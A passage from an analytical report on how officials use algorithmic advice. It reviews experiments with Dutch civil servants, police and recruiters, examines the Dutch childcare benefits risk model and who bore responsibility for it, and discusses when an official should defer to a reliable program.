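Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most likely reason the civil servants treated the Moroccan surname differently from the public is that the scandal had changed how officials reacted. About a third of all participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Professional training is another possible explanation, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other research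 has found discrimination among highly educated officials. The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought respectable, especially as the invitation came from a panel with links to the government.

That comparison offers only weak support because the subgroup is small and its gap is in the same direction as the full sample's. There is also no sample of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. Officials who had just watched a government fall over discrimination had reason both to be fairer and to appear fairer, and a questionnaire cannot separate the two. The civil servants in the sample were also nine years older on average than the Dutch civil service as a whole, and a smaller share were women.

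If the scandal did make officials warier, their decisions may not have improved, because someone who distrusts algorithms in general will reject more good outputs as well as more bad ones. No one knows how long any such effect lasted.

### Police officers and advice they agreed with

A prior view can also come from job experience. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this with 124 Dutch police officers in spring 2021. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose one of two places to go to help seal off the area. A mock system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the suspects' escape routes and recommended one of the two places.

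The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place most of them would choose. Cash-machine robbers, for example, nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, so experienced officers would wait near the motorway. The system randomly recommended either the place that fitted this judgement or the other one, with or without a short explanation. After each scenario, the officers rated how much they trusted the recommendation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

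| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation fitted professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

In a study by Selten and colleagues, police officers trusted a recommendation more when it fitted their judgement. The gap was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and even recommendations that conflicted with their judgement scored above the midpoint. These results do not support the paper's stronger claim that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Explanations made no statistically significant difference, although with 294 completed scenarios the study could have missed a small effect.

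Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. But an officer who would have gone to the motorway anyway will tend to trust a system that recommends going there, and his choice will count as following its advice even though he did not defer to it.

Giving more trust to congenial advice can also be perfectly reasonable. Suppose an officer is 80 per cent sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and that the system picks the right place 75 per cent of the time. If exactly one of the places is right, and the officer and the system make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system is right this time:

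- when it agrees with him, (0.8 × 0.75) ÷ (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.92
- when it disagrees with him, (0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43

So he should trust the same system far more when it agrees with him, provided his 80 per cent is based on real experience. A prejudice about Moroccan teachers produces the same behaviour without that justification. The calculation also fails if the system learned from records of where officers had gone, because it would then overlook the same things they do and its agreement would be much weaker evidence. Selten and colleagues worry about this case in particular, since officers will not correct an error that matches their own.

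### Recruiters and bankers with a biased program

An official who relies mostly on her own judgement might still be a useful check on a program that discriminates. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. The participants were not civil servants, but their task of choosing between applicants on the basis of a few facts and a grade is familiar in job centres and benefits offices.

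For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 ordinary people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, which measured how well they worked. Each also received a sum of money that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender, which measured how reliably they repaid. The researchers then trained two types of program to predict these results. The "fair" type used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" type also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

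In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. The researchers assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to decide with the fair program and 477 to decide with the generic one. They told the people with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they picked did well.

The professionals took little notice of either program. Even when the grades of the two applicants differed by two points, they picked the one with the higher grade only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair program no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and those with a program earned no more than those without.

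The generic program nevertheless changed whom the professionals chose. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair program favoured neither sex, and those with the generic program favoured men. All three groups favoured Germans.

The advice could reverse a preference among people who mostly ignored it because the generic program repeatedly pushed in the same direction, while the participants' own reasons for departing from it varied. Suppose recruiters would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and the program changes their minds in only five of those pairs, each time in the man's favour. They now choose the woman in 47. An agency could not detect this shift from any single decision, because each would look like the recruiter's own judgement.

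Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic program. It did not in their study, but they compared professionals who had the program only with professionals who did not, and not with the program deciding alone. Since the program strongly favoured men and the professionals rarely followed it, they probably discriminated against women much less than the program would have by itself. Whether human review counts as a safeguard therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with. Similarly, screeners in Allegheny reduced racial disparities only relative to a hypothetical hotline run by the score.

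The professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, and to the same extent with either program or none. Gaudeul and colleagues had feared that the fair program might give individual prejudices more influence, but it neither increased nor reduced their influence.

In interviews, 13 of the participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a program, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, officials have little chance of learning which outputs to doubt.

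The Commission's own summaries of the experiment can easily give opposite impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy design team, reported that the reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) puts more weight on the finding that they were just as likely to follow an unfair program as a fair one. Both statements are true, because the reviewers followed both programs equally little, but a reader who saw only the later one could think they had generally followed the advice.

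Other recent work on recruitment is more favourable to human reviewers. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, compared gender bias in recruiting by people, by an algorithm and by the two together, and they stress that human oversight is important for reducing an algorithm's bias. The two studies need not conflict, because a reviewer without strong prejudices can reduce the effect of a biased program and still decide worse than she would have without it.

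### What officials say about their own use of scores

All these participants knew they were in a study, and most were using the system for the first time. Fieldwork examines officials who use a system in their jobs. Most of Snow's interviewees described combining a tool with their own judgement, a habit for which she coined the word "artificing".

She identified five conditions that seemed to influence whether an official combined, ignored or deferred to the tool:

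- how well the official understood the tool
- what the official thought of human judgement
- whether the official saw any value in the tool
- whether the official had a chance to modify it
- whether it matched the official's expectations

A short experiment can reproduce only some of these. The imaginary school board members could not change how the score worked and had no past experience from which to judge its value.

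Interviews also have a weakness, because "using one's own judgement" can describe very different habits. One official reads the file and forms a view before looking at the score. Another sees the score first and then notices whatever in the file fits it. Both can honestly say that they combine the tool with their own judgement, though the second may end up agreeing with the score nearly every time. The recruiters and bankers interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues believed that they could judge best case by case, yet the generic program shifted the group's choices overall.

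Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer point out that the literature has mostly neglected how screen-level bureaucrats use algorithms. A researcher sitting beside an official could record whether she opens the original file before or after seeing the algorithm's result, which interviews and case records don't reliably show. But a serious fault in the system might never occur while the researcher is there, and staff may check more carefully while somebody is watching.

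### Why the methods give different pictures

Clerks in Poland accepted more than 96 per cent of the program's proposals, while only about 11 per cent of participants in the first two teacher experiments followed the algorithm. The officials and tasks differ, but the two methods would give very different figures even for the same person.

Suppose an official handles 1,000 files. In 900 of them, nothing on her screen contradicts the algorithm's recommendation, and she accepts it. In the other 100, a note or a phone call points the other way, and she follows the recommendation in 11. In an experiment that presented her only with contradictions, she would follow the recommendation 11 per cent of the time. Across all the files in her agency's records, she followed it in 911 out of 1,000, or 91 per cent. The same official would therefore seem independent if judged only by the experiment and might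 seem a rubber stamp if judged only by the records.

Now suppose that 50 of the 900 uncontradicted files would have looked different if she had opened an older record. She did not choose to trust the output over that evidence, because she never saw it. In an office, finding contrary evidence is often most of the work. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count a failure to search for further information as automation bias, but their task could not detect it because they put the written assessment next to the score, which left participants nothing to search for.

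Their experiments also left out much of the pressure officials work under. The first two excluded anyone who finished the questionnaire in under three minutes, which is a sensible way to remove careless answers but also removes the people most like an official rushing through a heavy caseload. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance on decision support, while accountability to others reduces it. An anonymous survey participant has no backlog and no supervisor, so it is hard to say in which direction the artificial setting distorts the result.

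Case records avoid the artificial setting of experiments and can cover years, which matters because officials' behaviour changes. Stevenson found that Kentucky judges released more defendants after the state made risk scores mandatory in pretrial release decisions in 2011, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. However, records usually show only what an official did, not why, as with the Polish clerks.

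Together these studies are strong evidence against the idea that officials simply follow algorithmic advice. Most people sided with a colleague when the colleague's account conflicted with a score, and police officers trusted a system less when it contradicted what they knew about robbers. But none of the experiments tested what officials do in routine cases, when the output looks plausible and checking it would take an hour. The caseworker with the score of 17 at least has her own view from the neighbour's call. If the score were 6 and the call vague, she might close the file without opening the old report, and a study of conflicting advice could not measure how often that happens.

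Psychologists have repeatedly found automation bias among pilots and medical staff, who work with equipment that is nearly always right, whereas most participants in the teacher experiments had never come across a public body's algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore warn that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that perform well, and they call for experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly.

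## The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The childcare benefits affair, which may have made Dutch civil servants warier of algorithms, began in Toeslagen ("benefits"), the office that helps parents pay for childcare. The office was then part of the tax authority. In *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone puts the number of families wrongly accused at more than 26,000, and starts the story with a self-learning algorithm. An algorithm did choose some of the families, but official reports also describe strict rules that turned small mistakes into large debts, and investigators who used nationality in their search for fraud. It matters which of these harmed a family, because different people were in charge of each.

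### What the model scored

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. Toeslagen pays it in advance, before anyone has checked the claim, and recovers any excess, usually long after the payment. This makes the scheme easy to abuse. Politicians had wanted a stronger effort against fraud since 2011, and the pressure grew after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

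From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen ran a risk classification model each month before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model worked. Staff trained it on thousands of applications that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The program weighted a few dozen indicators according to their statistical links with those results. It then gave every new or changed application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

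The score estimated the risk that an application contained an error. An application with miscounted childcare hours and one with an invented child would both have counted as examples of incorrect applications. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the office had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

The childcare indicators included the type of care, the distance between home and the childcare address, income, benefit debts, the number and ages of the children, and whether the applicant had a partner. Parents who paid only a small share of the costs themselves often scored higher, because officials had found more errors in their applications. Another indicator raised the score of anyone without Dutch nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën said it was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in the experience of staff, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes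 struggled with the application and made more mistakes. The second reason supports helping these applicants as much as it supports checking them.

Cofone lists dual nationality among the characteristics that raised the score, but an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) contradicts this. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that the model treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, whatever other nationality they held. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities either. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that.

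A deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. Toeslagen did not remove it from the childcare model until October 2018, and did so because it no longer helped to predict errors. By then the model's data included many more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality.

In late 2019 the office described the 1,000 childcare applications with the highest scores. A disproportionate number came from people who lived in cities, lacked Dutch nationality, had a family income below €20,000, had no partner, or used many hours of childcare for several children. This is partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias in the model.

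### What the official saw

Suppose a single mother asks for more benefit because her son will spend an extra day in childcare, and the model gives her application a high score. The program removes it from that month's automatic run. A second automatic step sets aside files that would interfere with an objection or complaint. Hers is not one of them, so it goes to an official in a supervision team. Accounts of the cut-off given to the regulator differed. An employee mentioned the 100 highest scores, while the office said it checked practically everything above 0.8.

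The official did not know her score or why the model had selected her. He compared her application with the legal requirements and, if something seemed wrong, asked her for documents. During the review she kept her old benefit but did not get the increase. A new applicant received nothing until the official finished the review, which sometimes took months.

He therefore received no output except the selection itself. He never saw the score, so he could not defer to it, and the model did not recommend a decision. Hiding the score might even have helped him judge independently, since an official who sees a 0.9 may keep looking until he finds a fault. But he still knew that something had singled out this file. If he had known that it was the distance to the childcare centre, he could have checked the two addresses and asked one question about the distance.

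Toeslagen also used the results of these checks to retrain the model. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that when parents did not send documents, or the office failed to record them properly, officials wrongly changed the benefit. If such cases entered the training data as incorrect applications, the model would have come to select parents who had trouble with paperwork. How often that happened is unknown.

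### How much harm came from the model

The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. If a missing document was enough for them to reduce it, some of those claims may have been valid, so the high rate does not prove that the model was accurate.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, examines a sample of files to find out whether parents selected by the model fared worse than others. It compares childcare files chosen by the model with files that the office had checked only because the benefit was high.

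| Childcare benefit | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 600 | 600 |
| Officials asked for documents | 448 | 499 |
| Parent's reply was missing or incomplete | 221 | 197 |
| Officials then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Officials marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 | 186 |
| Parent objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 |
| Objection or request succeeded | 46 | 51 |
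| State recognised the parent as a victim* | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

*Excludes 100 files in each group that staff had chosen because the parent was a recognised victim.

The office found no signs of harsher treatment after selection by the model. Apart from the marks for future checks, the figures support this. They also show that officials treated both groups badly. By law, an official had to send a reminder and wait for the deadline to pass before stopping a payment. The sample included 100 childcare payments that officials had stopped after the model selected them. Officials had asked 92 of these parents for documents, and 88 had sent only some of them or none. Only six of the 88 got a reminder.

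How a file had been selected therefore made little difference once it reached an official. The model did its harm earlier, by selecting parents for a process in which they could lose their benefit over one missing document. Foreigners were more likely to be selected. The study cannot measure this harm because it compared two groups that the office had already selected. Measuring it would require a third group of similar parents whom nobody had checked. The study also deliberately left aside whether the selections were justified.

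A parent who was eventually paid in full may still have been wronged. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020) argues that a system wrongs people if they could not reasonably endorse it. Whether they could depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges people by things they are responsible for, and how much is at stake. The paper's example is a scoring system in Washington, D.C., under which teachers could lose their jobs partly because their pupils were poor. A parent could reasonably accept being checked for unusual childcare hours, but she has much less reason to accept being checked for her nationality, particularly if she may have to wait months for the money.

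### Strict rules and fraud teams

The rules could ruin a family even if no model had selected it. Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could lead to a very large repayment. A parent who could not show that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill might have to repay the whole year's benefit.

Toeslagen also labelled some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could deny them a personal repayment plan. It gave this label to about 12 per cent of the childcare applicants selected by the model (3,085 of 26,054), compared with less than 1 per cent of the rent applicants. At times Toeslagen applied the label simply because a debt exceeded a certain amount, so a parent could look dishonest only because the rules had produced a large debt. This practice may explain the higher rate among childcare applicants, whose debts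 tended to be larger.

Other families came to the attention of fraud investigators. From 2013 a joint team of the tax authority, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, looked for people who organised benefit fraud, often through childcare agencies. It worked from tips from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax authority. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that investigators then requested data on the parents, including any second nationality. In two cases they requested data on everyone with a particular nationality. They occasionally looked up the parents' risk scores but did not use the model to choose their cases. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2023 that the use of scores by such joint teams had not directly caused benefits to be reduced or stopped.

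One of the complaints that prompted the regulator's investigation came from a day-care centre in Almere. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reported that Toeslagen had stopped benefits for half the centre's parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin. The risk model alone would not explain a group like this well.

### What the regulator and parliament found

The regulator found three breaches of privacy law. Toeslagen had kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants without needing them, used nationality in the risk model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The last two were also discriminatory. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million because, as data controller, he was legally answerable for how Toeslagen used personal data. He accepted the findings.

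The investigation had taken a long time. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it had no data on second nationalities and did not select applicants by nationality. The director of Toeslagen corrected this in April 2019. According to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled his staff several times.

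In February 2024, a parliamentary committee of inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and that the office had passed on unlawfully processed data and risk scores. It also found that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. In 2021, the ministry had told parliament that staff used only indicators with predictive value. The two accounts conflict unless an indicator can predict which claims officials will mark as wrong without being relevant to whether those claims are wrong.

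### Who was responsible

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. He has the power to do so but fears his colleagues' anger, so he appoints a committee that he knows will vote his way and then tells them that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. A person launders her agency if five conditions hold:

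1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She ensures that another person or process has a part in causing the outcome.
3. She credits that person or process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures how much she caused herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

A chair who appoints the same committee because he believes in departmental democracy, and who answers for that choice, has not laundered his responsibility. The first condition is also demanding, because a person is morally responsible only if her role covers the matter, her actions helped cause the outcome, and she had the capacity to be responsible, which includes access to the relevant information.

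Agency laundering shifts blame to the computer, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can shift to the human operator instead. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator has little control over the automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A public agency uses its staff in the same way when it blames the person at the screen for the system's failure.

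Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, are concerned with responsibility that ends up with nobody. They call an arrangement that lets this happen an "ethics sink", and argue that it results from decisions about the design of the technology and the institution, not from AI as such. They set three requirements for using AI in a bureaucracy:

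- The agency keeps clear and just lines of human accountability.
- The people whose work the system supports can verify that it works correctly.
- The agency introduces AI only where it does not weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy, meaning its faithful execution of the law, or its stewardship, meaning its care for the long-term stability of public institutions.

By the standard of Rubel and colleagues, the reviewing official was not responsible for the selection, because he had not set up the model and could not see why it selected a file, but he was responsible for his own check. If a mother asks why he has stopped her benefit and he replies that the computer picked out her file, he is starting to launder his own part in the decision. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone concerns how others might use him to absorb blame. The ministry stressed that the model took no decisions and that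 staff always decided by hand. This is true, but it makes the official look like the source of the trouble. Nextens wrote that officials had broken privacy law for years, though the regulator had fined the minister. Much of the formal blame fell on the minister and on the government, which resigned, so the reviewing officials were at most a partial crumple zone.

Schmitz and Bryson would blame the official least. They describe a bargain in which civil servants set aside some of their own moral convictions and, in return, bear little or no blame for decisions that comply with the organisation's restrictions. At Toeslagen the official accepted the restrictions, but could not verify the model to meet Schmitz and Bryson's second requirement.

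The managers could have found out much more. They could order an analysis of the scores, and over the years the office had checked some applications chosen at random. With enough random checks, staff could have compared error rates among flagged and unflagged people, and among Dutch and foreign applicants. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted that the office had evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of files and the financial results, but had not thought enough about the model's purpose and its output as a whole. The management adopted the model's data protection assessment in March 2021, eight months after shutting the model down because it did not meet privacy law, and almost eight years after first using it in 2013.

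Rubel and colleagues could hold such a manager responsible, because she had access to the information even if she never looked at it. But neglect does not make her a launderer unless she also used the model to avoid giving an account. For Schmitz and Bryson the neglect is enough, because they regard a design that allows an ethics sink as negligent whether or not its designers meant to hide anything. Their view fits the Dutch managers better, since the official reports contain much more evidence of managers who failed to examine the model than of managers who used it to avoid giving an account.

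The tax authority's denial in 2017 does not quite fit the definition of laundering, although it looks like the clearest case. The authority made a false statement about its own practice. It did not claim to be blameless because a neutral model had chosen the parents. The division of work is a better candidate. The model only selected a parent, and the official who then decided her case did not know why she had been selected, so the official could not answer her if she asked "why me?" If the office relied on this arrangement to avoid answering her, it laundered its agency. If nobody had thought about her question, the arrangement was still an ethics sink.

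The affair also exposes a weakness in the first of Schmitz and Bryson's requirements. A clear line of accountability ran from the official through the management to the minister, and the regulator eventually used it. But for seven years it did little to help parents, because those accountable for the model had not examined it and the staff handling the files had no way to do so. Being able to verify the system seems to matter more than knowing who is ultimately responsible for it.

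### "I followed the system"

This defence is a good one if an official at Toeslagen means that he checked the files the model sent him. He could not have known that nationality raised the score, and he could not have worked it out from his own files because he never saw the ones the model did not select. But he could see applicants' nationality on his screen. If he was checking mostly foreign single parents month after month, he had reason to ask a manager how the office chose them. He could have asked, though he might not have got an answer.

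The defence is weaker if he means that the system made him stop a payment. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, observe that an employee often finds it difficult or even impossible to reject a computer's proposed decision, although officials must be able to explain their decisions to citizens. The Polish clerks were in that position, but the Toeslagen official was not, because the model's output included no proposed decision. He could check in his own file whether a reminder had gone out, without any knowledge of statistics.

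But his instructions may have been unlawful. In some work processes the office stopped the payment when it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait. An official who followed that procedure broke the law. Schmitz and Bryson's bargain protects him only if the organisation's restrictions are lawful. Those who designed the procedure deserve most of the blame, but an official who knew the legal deadline should at least have raised the matter.

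Of the official's decisions, marking a parent for future manual checks is the hardest to excuse, because the guidelines did not settle when to do this and the choice was his. Officials marked 39 per cent of the childcare applicants in the model's sample in this way, after a check whose origin they could not explain.

### Compensation and new models

In 2020 the state began to compensate parents, and a separate organisation assesses their claims. A recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000. By January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected were also recognised victims. They receive compensation for how the office treated them, which may include the manual check that followed selection. By December 2024 the government had not decided whether selection by the model should itself entitle people to a payment. A foreign parent whom the office checked and then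 paid the correct amount two months late may have lost little money, but she has a serious complaint about discrimination.

The office has said it will now use the old model only for research. It no longer combines the reminder with the end of a payment, and it has deleted all manual-check marks more than a year old. In October 2024 the data protection authority advised the government on how European limits on automated decisions apply to selection tools. Ministers have since accepted that public bodies need a common approach.

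Toeslagen still selects applications for checking because it cannot examine them all by hand. In 2021 it tested a simpler method on 500 applications for rent benefit. Staff used their experience to choose indicators, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, and the program did not weight them by past errors. The official handling a file knew why it had been selected and told the tenant. By the end of 2024 the office was running a second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit, and it planned to complete a human rights assessment before regular use. An official who knows that the rent has changed three times can ring the tenant and ask which figure is right. But he cannot tell from his own files whether the indicators select some groups of tenants more often than others, so someone with access to all the applications has to check.

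## The case for deferring to a reliable system, worked through one benefit file

Toeslagen never checked its model's output closely enough to give officials good reason to rely on it. But an official whose agency has measured how often its program is right may do worse by trusting her own judgement.

Suppose Anna Berg decides applications for a rent allowance in a city benefits office. The allowance is for tenants who will earn less than €24,000 in the coming year. For each applicant, a machine-learning program uses past tax returns and figures for the applicant's trade to recommend "pay" or "refuse". Anna cannot follow its calculations. A year later, the applicant's tax return shows whether the program's recommendation was right, as it was for 900 of the last 1,000 applications.

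Today Anna has the file of Mr Costa, a self-employed tiler, and the program recommends refusing his claim. She would have approved it, but only because he reminds her of other tilers who turned out to earn little.

### Replacing one's own reasons

An epistemic authority is someone in a much better position than you to find out the truth about a subject. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks how people should respond if software can be one. It uses a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. The authority must be able and prepared to help a person reach a goal such as forming true beliefs, it must be in a substantially better position than she is, and she must correctly believe this. Authority in this sense is relative to the person, so a junior clerk in the tax office might be an authority for Anna on tilers' incomes without being an expert among his colleagues.

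Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons, which would rule out most programs. Lange doubts this requirement because some programs already seem to act as authorities. Anna's decision depends on whether the program predicts incomes better than she does, not on whether it can be called an authority, and this example assumes that it does predict better. Her office once had staff decide old applications without the program, and Anna got 75 per cent right.

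One view is that she should then stop weighing her own impression. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's directive pre-empts a person's own reasons, replacing them rather than adding to them. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief, and Lange calls the version for software "AI Preemptionism". The main support for this view is the track-record argument. If a source is reliably right more often than you are, you will do best by adopting its verdict, and any compromise with your own view risks making you less accurate.

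Anna's figures support this for ordinary disagreements. If she and the program make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 300 of 1,000 files, and the program will be right in 225 of those. Her disagreement with the program about Mr Costa should therefore, on its own, make her think she is probably wrong.

Sometimes she has much better evidence than usual. When it is good enough to make her right 95 per cent of the time, the program will be right in only about a third of their disagreements. An official who weighed every reason correctly would follow the program in ordinary disagreements, as pre-emption requires, but depart from it in these. So the argument for ignoring her own reasons must be that she would weigh them badly, which is quite plausible. Someone who is often wrong about incomes may also be wrong about which of her hunches deserve 95 per cent confidence. Most of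 the recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues tested would have earned more by always taking the advice.

### Adding the output to one's own reasons

Lange rejects pre-emption. He argues that three objections philosophers have raised against deferring in this way to human authorities become more serious with software.

An authority may have overlooked something that the layperson knows. Suppose Anna finds a hospital letter in the file saying that Mr Costa broke his wrist last month. If a colleague had advised her to refuse the claim, she could ask him whether he knew about the wrist. When the advice comes from a program with a strong record, people may assume that it has already accounted for whatever they have noticed, and so disregard a good reason to doubt its recommendation.

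Another objection, which Lange takes from Jennifer Lackey, is that pre-emption can trap people in a community whose authorities deserve no trust, because they have learned to set aside the doubts that might free them. A human authority may give some warning by hesitating or contradicting himself, but a program usually doesn't. Lange is thinking partly of systems that shape everything their users see, and a program in one benefits office has far less reach. But Anna could end up in a smaller version of the same trap if her only knowledge of what a normal tiler earns came from years of the program's recommendations.

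The last objection concerns what is left when she gives up her own reasons. A human expert usually has reasons that others can at least partly reconstruct. Anna would exchange a weak case about Mr Costa's earnings for the single word "refuse". This is a loss of understanding, and it would matter if he rang to ask why. It does not show that she would be wrong more often, so a defender of pre-emption could accept it and still recommend deference. (Home-care cuts in Arkansas raise the separate issue of what she owes him even when the program is right.)

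Lange's alternative belongs to a family of theories that philosophers call total evidence views. The output counts as a weighty reason, and the user adds it to the reasons she already has. In practice, he would have her defer by default, and withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
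- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Before Anna finds the letter, none of these situations applies. Her impression of tilers is not a comparable authority, and the program already uses past earnings in the trade. She should defer, and for that file Lange's rule gives the same result as the pre-emption view he rejects. The two views partly overlap, since some defenders of pre-emption also accept that evidence against a source can cancel its authority. They differ on the fourth situation. The letter is not evidence against the program in general, but Lange would still let Anna consider it in her decision.

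His rule covers when she should stop deferring, but not what she should do next. A reason to recheck Mr Costa's earnings does not by itself justify paying him.

Lange also claims that officials who must watch for exceptions keep up their skills, and that human control can be justified without appeal to moral or political values, because somebody has to notice when the exceptions apply. This justification is sound, but it supports oversight only by people who can notice the exceptions. The claim about skills is more doubtful. If Anna follows the program in 95 files out of 100, she gets little practice at estimating incomes, and the five exceptions will be the hardest files. To keep up her skills, she would probably need to work regularly without the program, as pilots need to practise flying by hand.

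### Evidence against an output

Lange calls the hospital letter a defeater, meaning information that gives a reason to doubt or reject an output one would otherwise accept. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the output is a poor guide in this case, whether or not it is true. The letter is a rebutting defeater, because a tiler with a broken wrist is likely to earn less. If Anna discovered that the program had used another Costa's tax return, she would have an undercutting defeater, because she would lose her reason to believe that the tiler earns too much without learning anything about what he does earn.

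Let *H* be the claim that Mr Costa will earn too much and *E* the recommendation to refuse. A rebutting defeater *R* makes *H* less likely even for someone who has never seen the recommendation, so P(*H* | *R*) < P(*H*). An undercutting defeater *U* may leave the probability of *H* unchanged on its own, but it brings P(*H* | *E* and *U*) closer to P(*H*) than P(*H* | *E*) is.

Of the last 1,000 applications, the program recommended refusing 300 and paying 700. It was wrong about 45 of the refusals and 55 of the payments, so 310 applicants (255 + 55) earned too much. A recommendation to refuse therefore raises the chance that an applicant earned too much from 31 to 85 per cent (255 of 300). If the program used the wrong Costa's return, its recommendation gives Anna no reason to raise her estimate above 31 per cent.

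The letter has a more moderate effect. Suppose such injuries are four times as common among applicants who end up below the limit as among those above it. Then the odds that he will earn too much fall from 255:45 to about 64:45, and the chance that the refusal is wrong rises from 15 to 41 per cent.

This calculation works only if the program had not already taken the wrist injury into account. If the hospital had reported the injury and the program had allowed for it, Anna would be counting it twice. To add an output to her own reasons properly, she must know which of those reasons it already reflects, so Lange's advice is hardest to follow with the least transparent programs. A list of the documents and facts the program used would be enough for her to see that the letter is new, even without the formula.

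Agencies can consider in advance how the program might go wrong and give officials the relevant information, so that officials don't have to discover defeaters by chance.

| Why the output may be wrong | What the agency could provide | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The program is imperfect even on familiar cases | Its past error rate on files like this one | Undercutting |
| Conditions have changed, or the applicant is unusual | A warning that the file differs from those in the training data | Undercutting |
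| A relevant fact is missing | A chance for the applicant to send documents before a refusal | Rebutting |
| The program treats a group unfairly | A note that the recommendation would change if only his nationality did | Undercutting |

The last of these tests can miss unfairness, because a program that ignores nationality may use postcodes that closely correlate with it. None of the tests offers much protection against a program built on a coincidence in old data, so specialists have to rule that out before the agency buys the program.

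Warnings also take time to check and can be wrong. Suppose a warning appears on 30 of the program's 100 mistaken recommendations and on 45 of its 900 correct ones. Most of the warnings are then false alarms, and if Anna reversed every recommendation that carried one, the number of right decisions would fall from 900 to 885. The warnings are still valuable if she treats them as a reason to open the file, because the 75 files they mark contain 30 of the 100 errors.

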